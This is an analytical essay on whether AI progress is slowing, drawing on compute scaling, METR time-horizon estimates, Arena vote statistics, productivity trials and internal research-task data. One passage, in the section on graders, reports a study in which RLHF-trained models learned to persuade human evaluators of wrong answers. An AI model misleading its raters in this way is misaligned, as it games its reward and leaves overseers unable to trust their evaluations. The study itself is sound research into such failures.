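By design, the model leaves out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without needing more compute. It also leaves out human researchers, but adding them changes little. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

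Whitfill and colleagues checked one prediction of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but share a training method. On logarithmic axes, the plot of horizon against compute was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. They don't consider this decisive, and other models of progress predict the same line. The same data imply algorithmic progress of about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2x to 37x.

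One forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A model with a one-month horizon at 50% success would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

Falling returns would add to the delay from slower inputs, so a slowdown can have both causes at once. When Whitfill and colleagues treated the flattening in their data as real, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success grew from two years to seven.

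The dates in this forecast soon became outdated because they assume a seven-month doubling time, and METR's results were already ahead of that trend by May 2026. The lengths of the delays depend on the same trend. The proportional relationship could still hold under a faster trend, but METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the relationship unless compute for experiments grew faster.

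Kwa and colleagues had earlier expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons only somewhat, because developers would invest more in algorithms. That is plausible if better algorithms come mainly from people or AI assistance. If they come mainly from experiments on scarce chips, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, developers can do much less to compensate.

### The missing figures

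Outsiders can't complete this accounting for the leading closed models of 2026, because they don't know the models' training compute. The largest training run of known size is that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. If training compute grew 5x a year from there, the largest run would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, but no public figure is available to check this.

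A developer's total compute is a poor guide to the size of its final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes new estimates of the compute that five leading developers use, but these combine research, training and inference. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Analysts also don't know how compute is split between pre-training and post-training.

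The available growth rates can be misleading too, because the models with the most compute often aren't the most capable. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs were growing 5x a year, but that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which is growth of at most 1.6x a year. An analyst who used the 5x figure to estimate returns to compute would be dividing the best models' progress by the compute growth of a different group of models.

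Suppose last year's best model scored 152 on the ECI and this year's scores 158, about half the usual gain. The developer may have used no more compute than last year and gained the 6 points from better methods. Or it may have used ten times more, and a tenfold increase now adds only 6 points instead of 12. The developer could find out which by training a smaller model with the same recipe.

If the developer trains the new recipe with a tenth of the compute, it should score about 146 with unchanged returns and 152 with halved returns. Scores typically scatter by about 2 points, so a single pair of models would leave some doubt, and comparing several sizes would be better. These models should also be close in size to the leading model, because some methods show their full benefit only at large scale.

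## When users and raters cannot see an improvement

Many people judge AI progress by trying a new model and seeing whether it seems better than the last one. That works while models still fail at ordinary questions. Once a model answers those well, it can improve only on questions that few users ask, or by making fewer of the errors that users don't notice. Someone who asks for recipes and polite emails will see little difference between two models, even if one can solve mathematics problems that the other can't. People also often ask questions because they don't know the answers, so they can't tell when a model gets them wrong.

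### How often a judge prefers the better model

Suppose an older model is right on 90% of prompts and a newer one on 99%, and their errors are independent. The newer model alone is right on 0.99 × 0.10 = 9.9% of prompts, and the older one alone on 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9%. On the other 89.2%, both are right or both wrong. A perfect judge who splits these ties evenly prefers the newer model on 9.9 + 44.6 = 54.5% of prompts, although it makes a tenth as many errors.

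A judge who detects only 30% of the differences, and guesses the rest of the time, prefers the newer model 51.4% of the time. In general,

preference = 50% + detection rate × (difference in accuracy) / 2

Telling a preference rate p from a coin toss with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 1.96 / (p − 0.5)² votes, the number at which p is 2.8 standard errors from 0.5.

| Accuracy of the two models | Differences detected | Preference for the better model | Votes needed |
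| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 99% | all | 54.5% | 1,000 |
| 90% and 99% | 30% | 51.4% | 11,000 |
| 99% and 99.9% | all | 50.5% | 97,000 |
| 99% and 99.9% | 30% | 50.1% | 1.1 million |

Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy cuts errors tenfold, just as going from 90% to 99% does, but it takes about 100 times as many votes to detect. If developers cut the error rate tenfold every two years, raters would see one modest improvement and then almost nothing.

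Much of the noise comes from guessing. If judges reported a tie whenever they saw no difference, about 90 prompts would be enough in the first row and about 300 in the second.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a leaderboard built on votes like these. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The organizers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which one model's chance of beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. On the usual scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, a 54.5% win rate corresponds to a gap of 31 points and 51.4% to a gap of 9.

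How often people prefer a better model depends on which prompts they enter. Suppose two models both answer every ordinary prompt correctly, but the older one gets 20% of hard prompts right and the newer one 80%. If 5% of prompts are hard, a perfect judge prefers the newer model 51.5% of the time, and it takes about 8,700 votes to detect the difference. If half the prompts are hard, that rises to 65%, and about 90 votes are enough. A separate ranking for hard prompts can therefore show progress that is hard to detect in the overall score.

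Tone can even reverse the ranking. In the example with 30% detection, voters see no difference in correctness on about 97% of prompts. If they pick the older model on 52% of those because they prefer its tone, the newer model wins only 49.4% of all votes and ranks below the older one, which makes ten times as many errors.

Developers can also raise their scores by choosing what to submit. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Arena votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the organizers let a few developers test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

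Picking the highest-scoring variant raises the reported score even if all the variants are equally good. If each variant gets 1,000 votes, its score has a typical error of about 11 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high. That is two-thirds of the gap between the 90% and 99% models. New votes after the release would gradually correct this error, but they wouldn't remove the advantage of a variant chosen because its style suits Arena voters.

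Access to the votes also helps. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Some of the researchers acknowledake a stake in the dispute because they work at Cohere, which submits its own models.

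These practices can hide a slowdown by raising scores faster than ability improves, but they can also make it look as if there is a slowdown when there isn't. If a developer publishes the best of 27 variants one year and enters a single model the next, its gain in the second year will look too small. Long-run comparisons on the Arena are also difficult because the organizers quietly removed 205 of the 243 models from voting, and the Bradley-Terry rating method needs enough comparisons to link old models to new ones.

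### Graders who reward convincing answers

Human approval and correctness can also diverge during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on a reward meant to reflect what people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained on an imperfect reward of this kind learned to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong.

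The researchers then tried a perfect reward, given to one model only for correct answers to questions and to another only for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering model's reward didn't depend on how well it explained its answers, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

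The models in this experiment are old, and a stronger one might explain its answers better without special training. But accuracy did improve here while ratings stayed nearly flat, an effect the rater calculation only predicts. The result also makes a rise in ratings hard to interpret unless someone checks the answers independently.

### The reception of GPT-5

Landymore reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many fans felt it was worse to talk to than its predecessor. But METR's central estimates put its time horizon almost exactly on trend. On the newer task suite, GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, compared with 121 for o3, which was released 113 days earlier. That is a 1.77-fold increase, while METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023 implies a 1.82-fold increase. The intervals around the two estimates overlap, so the true gain is uncertain.

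Few people chatting with GPT-5 would have noticed a gain of that kind. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, as is typical, raising the 50% horizon from 121 to 214 minutes increases success on two-hour tasks from 50% to 62%. On five-minute tasks, success rises only from 94% to 96%. A perfect judge would need about 540 votes to detect the first difference and about 15,000 to detect the second. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so these numbers are only a rough guide to ordinary conversations.

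Expectations probably made the disappointment worse, because the name invited comparison with GPT-4 rather than with o3.

Many users also didn't get the model that did best on the benchmarks. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 used a router to send each prompt to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Suppose the reasoning model is 10 percentage points more accurate than its predecessor, and the fast model is only 2 points more accurate than its own. If the router sends 90% of prompts to the fast model, users get an average gain of 2.8 points.

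The complaint about tone may still have been accurate, since people are good judges of whether they enjoy a conversation. But that complaint isn't much evidence about how well the model solves hard problems. Users may also have been right that the new model didn't help with their own work. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it measured may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

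### Errors that users do notice

Visible mistakes are also a poor guide to the rate of progress. In April 2024, Marcus argued in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* that progress since GPT-4 had slowed. He pointed to small gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on the New York Times puzzle Connections. He also noted that the latest model still made things up and committed silly errors.

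Marcus recognized that scores near the top of MMLU have little room to rise, and chose Connections because models were far from its ceiling. He was also right about the previous year, when GPT-4 held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) almost throughout. But Epoch AI later dated the ECI's acceleration to the same month as his essay.

He couldn't have learned that from the silly errors. If a million people each ask ten questions, a model that is wrong 10% of the time gives a million wrong answers, and one that is wrong 1% of the time gives 100,000. Either is more than enough to fill social media with embarrassing examples. To learn whether the error rate has fallen, someone has to count the correct answers as well.

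### Developers who felt faster

People can also see an improvement that isn't there. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*).

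Outside experts misjudged the effect even more. Economists predicted a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains how METR made the comparison fair. The developers estimated how long each task would take before they knew whether they could use AI on it, and METR compared the actual times with those estimates. The developers necessarily knew which tasks allowed AI while working on them, so their expectations could have affected how they worked. The confidence interval for the extra time taken with AI is also wide, from 2% to 39%.

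METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but considers these data very weak evidence of how much.

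The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. The tasks AI helps with most were therefore the most likely to be missing, so METR thinks its estimates are probably too low.

A trial like this could show a plateau in productivity while AI keeps getting more useful. Suppose AI cuts the time a developer spends on half of their tasks by 10% and on the other half by 60%, and a year later the 60% has risen to 80%. If the developer submits only tasks from the first half, the trial finds a 10% saving in both years.

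### Speed and value

Surveys avoid this selection of tasks, but their results depend on what respondents are asked. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

People use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done, which helps explain the difference. Suppose a researcher's main work used to fill a 40-hour week and now takes 20 hours with AI. She spends the other 20 on charts and small tools that would have taken 200 hours without AI but are worth only as much as 10 hours of her main work. She does 240 hours' worth of tasks in 40 hours, so she is six times as fast. The value of her week has risen 1.25 times, from 40 hours of main work to the equivalent of 50.

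METR has reasons to think even the answers about value are too high. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group. Seven respondents claimed a gain of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. METR could see public results of the work for two of them, and is confident that both were overstating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also be unusual.

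The same survey isn't evidence of a slowdown, although its figures could be read that way. Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. That would be growth of 54% in the first year and 25% in the second, but respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory and could only guess at the one for 2027.

### The twelvefold claim at Anthropic

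In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model in October 2026 rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports this figure as an average and says it was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae describes it as the upper end of the answers.

According to Infobae, METR saw the polls during its assessment of Anthropic and treated them as very weak evidence. Staff had answered with little effort, and one person's gain isn't the same as faster progress for the whole company. If AI makes coding 12 times as fast and coding is half of a job, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. Researchers may also still have to wait for experiments to run.

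In May 2026, METR had already found that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed (METR, 2026).

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts an earlier, smaller claim. It guesses that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require speeding up researchers' work about fivefold, and says another group's model implies about eightfold. If either figure is right, a real twelvefold gain should have more than doubled Anthropic's pace. METR's central estimate was only a doubling, which suggests the polls were too high, although METR wouldn't have been surprised by a tripling.

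Records of people's work give lower or less certain figures. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, which implied time savings of 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit because they cover only tasks for which people chose to use the tool. Kwa (2026) infers from the amount of code merged at Anthropic that coding agents more than doubled its researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

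A biased poll could still reveal a trend if the bias stayed the same. If staff always overstated their gain threefold, a reported rise from 6 to 12 would mean a real rise from 2 to 4. But the bias can easily change as people shift to tasks that AI does quickly, or as they come to expect more from each new model. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than individual staff. It also wants to survey the same people again to compare the gain they predicted with the gain they later report.

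## Progress on benchmarks against progress on real work

Benchmark scores can keep rising while people get little more done with AI, so someone who complains of a plateau may be right about their own work. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that something close to this is happening.

### Naam's comparison

In a September essay on the blog Noahpinion, Naam compared AI's 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, on benchmarks and on real research work. He estimated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that METR's time horizon roughly doubles with every five ECI points. This gave about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. On tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to their agents between January and July, he put the horizon at about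 15 minutes. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time.

The gap was larger in November. Naam found that, with the ECI score matched to the model doing the work, the converted horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. His converted estimate for the best model on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, predicted horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario or the converted estimates implied.

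The size of the gap depends heavily on the conversion. Switching from the matched model to the best model makes the gap four times as large. Naam's figure for the best model also rose from 11 hours in the September essay to 26.7 hours in the November one, although Astra led the ECI in September. METR's 80% estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which Naam cites, is three hours, still about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

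### How OpenAI judged success

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) explains the method behind the first set of figures. The tasks were whatever members of the research organization asked coding agents to do, so they changed from month to month. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

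METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Witkin points out that METR scores them all automatically, one of five differences that its researchers acknowledge. Lee notes that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that goals shift, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. METR found in March 2026 that many code changes that pass the SWE-bench tests would not be merged into the project. This supports Naam's view that a benchmark horizon overstates the length of the real tasks an AI can handle.

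But part of the gap may come from differences in how well people know the code. METR's outside contractors sometimes took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, a 12-minute task could take one of METR's testers between one and three and a half hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold.

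Google's figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as updated on 13 October 2026. The figure strengthens Naam's case only if Google chose its tasks and judged success in much the same way as OpenAI. It also covers only one model, so it can't show a growth rate.

### A low level and a slow rate

If horizons on real work are always 33 times shorter than those on benchmarks, they still double at the same pace. A short horizon therefore doesn't show that growth is slow, and Naam needs separate evidence about growth.

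A second post with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), gives success rates without human help for March and October. We can estimate horizons from these rates by placing each group of tasks at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale and drawing a success curve like METR's through the two points.

| | March | October | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
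| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little slower than METR's four months. At 14 ECI points a year, Epoch AI's rule of thumb gives 3.1-fold growth over the same seven months. Even without the curve, the task length at a given success rate had at least doubled, because the agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had done in March on tasks half as long.

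The 80% horizon barely moved, as Naam says. The estimates in the last row extrapolate far below two hours, but they are close to his figures of 12 and 15 minutes. Agents improved a lot on long tasks but still failed a sizable share of short ones, which flattened the curve.

Impossible requests could also have this effect, and Naam lists them among the criticisms he answers. Suppose a tenth of the requests could not succeed, for example because the researcher had described the task wrongly. The same success rates would then put the 80% horizon on the feasible requests at about 15 minutes in March and 26 minutes in October. That is faster growth than the table shows, but still much slower than the growth at 50%.

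Naam's trend also covers only June to October, and a four-month doubling time implies a single doubling in that period. On October's curve, one doubling would raise success on tasks of a given length from 80% to about 86%. In September, OpenAI plotted only results with at least 50 sessions from at least 50 users. With 50 sessions, the typical error is about 6 points, as large as the expected change. Most of OpenAI's results probably include many more sessions, but five months of data is still too little to conclude that the 80% horizon will keep lagging.

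### A changing mix of tasks

The success rate also depends on the kind of work researchers delegate. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 43% of those to build research infrastructure and 25% of those to write software for inference and serving.

Suppose half of all requests are for monitoring and half are for inference software, and the overall success rate is 52%. If researchers come to trust the agents more and make inference software 80% of their requests, the rate drops to 36%, even though the agents are no worse at either kind of work. Sorting tasks by length doesn't solve the problem, because an easy kind of work and a hard kind can take a person the same time.

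The bias could make the 2.6-fold growth in the table too high or too low. OpenAI said in September that researchers were delegating more high-level work, which would probably hold the success rate down. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. OpenAI could find out the direction of the bias by saving a sample of old requests and running each new model on them.

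### Replies from Anthropic's data and from forecasters

Naam also answers the criticism that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied. The best evidence for that is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it can't show that messier work has sped up. According to passages that thezvi quotes, METR also heard that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone. Naam notes that Anthropic's chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none fully autonomously.

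Naam calls Anthropic's redactions to METR's public report irresponsible. They weaken both sides' arguments, because outsiders can't tell which side the hidden evidence would support.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, argues that most forecasts of the past 18 months were too slow. He found that superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. For the most part, only AI company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. This conflicts with Naam less than it seems to, because the AI 2027 forecast was much faster than the typical one, so progress could easily beat most forecasts and still fall short of AI 2027.

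### Tasks that need judgment

AI may also improve more slowly on real work because models are harder to train for it. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is much harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. On some kinds of work, this would slow improvement as well as lower the level of performance.

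Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind in their November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him.

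These results are good evidence that models are weaker at judgment than at coding, but much weaker evidence about the rate of improvement. If an evaluation design must score 8 out of 10 to be useful, and successive models produce designs that score 2, 4 and 6, the number of useful designs stays at zero while the models improve steadily. To measure progress, METR would need to grade the quality of each design and repeat the task with later models.

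OpenAI's interviews with its researchers hint that AI may be contributing more to research ideas. Pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas they identified for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited every idea to people. These are a few employees' recollections about two models, so they can't establish a trend.

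### Bottlenecks after the code is written

AI can make one part of a job much faster without increasing what the whole job produces. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

A bottleneck in review could produce numbers like these. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and its reviewers can check 13. If AI raises the number written to 28, an increase of 180%, the team can release only 13, an increase of 30%. If the next model raises the number written to 50, the team still releases 13. Someone who counted only releases would see one modest improvement followed by a plateau, even though the second model was a large advance on the first.

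The flat downloads are harder to interpret. The additional releases may have contained little that users wanted. But users also have limited time for new software, so total downloads could stay flat even if the software got better.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects bottlenecks to persist in most office work. He argues that people will give AI any task they understand well enough to specify, and will keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. At many companies, AI already writes nearly all the code. He says these companies ship software moderately faster, but the benefit to users is unclear. He treats this as the best default expectation for AI research, not as proof of what will happen there.

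OpenAI's figures fit that expectation so far. The amount of work its agents did per researcher rose 11-fold between May and October. Its internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's estimate, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But developers start work on a model months before they can measure it, so the index would not yet show most of the effect of the agents used in October. OpenAI also says that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, and that available compute may matter more as other limits disappear.

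Bottlenecks can also disappear. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held to help researchers fix failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them and worked on other improvements instead. In the earlier example, if AI also learned to review changes, releases could jump from 13 a week to 50 without the model suddenly getting better at writing code.

Usefulness can therefore grow faster than capability as well as more slowly. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and the researcher must do the task from scratch if the attempt fails. At March's success rate of 23%, delegating the task wastes 19 minutes on average. At October's rate of 46%, it saves 23 minutes. The agent becomes worth using once it succeeds more than a third of the time. Someone who tried it in March and gave up would have missed the change.

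### When both claims can be true

The claims that AI is still improving and that it has stopped becoming more useful can both be true if they concern different tasks, success rates or stages of the work. For example, an OpenAI researcher who checks everything agents produce could truthfully report that they now handle much longer tasks than in March, while a colleague who delegates only what needs no checking could report almost no change. A model can also be better than its predecessor in some ways and worse in others. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways, though that is one user's impression.

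The claims conflict only when they refer to the same tasks, success rate and period. A company could settle such a dispute about its own work by rerunning a fixed set of past requests on each new model and recording how long people spend checking the results. If success on those requests kept rising while finished output stayed flat, the cause would be elsewhere in the process, such as review or a shortage of compute. If success on the requests stopped rising while benchmark scores kept rising, the complaint of a plateau would be correct for that work.
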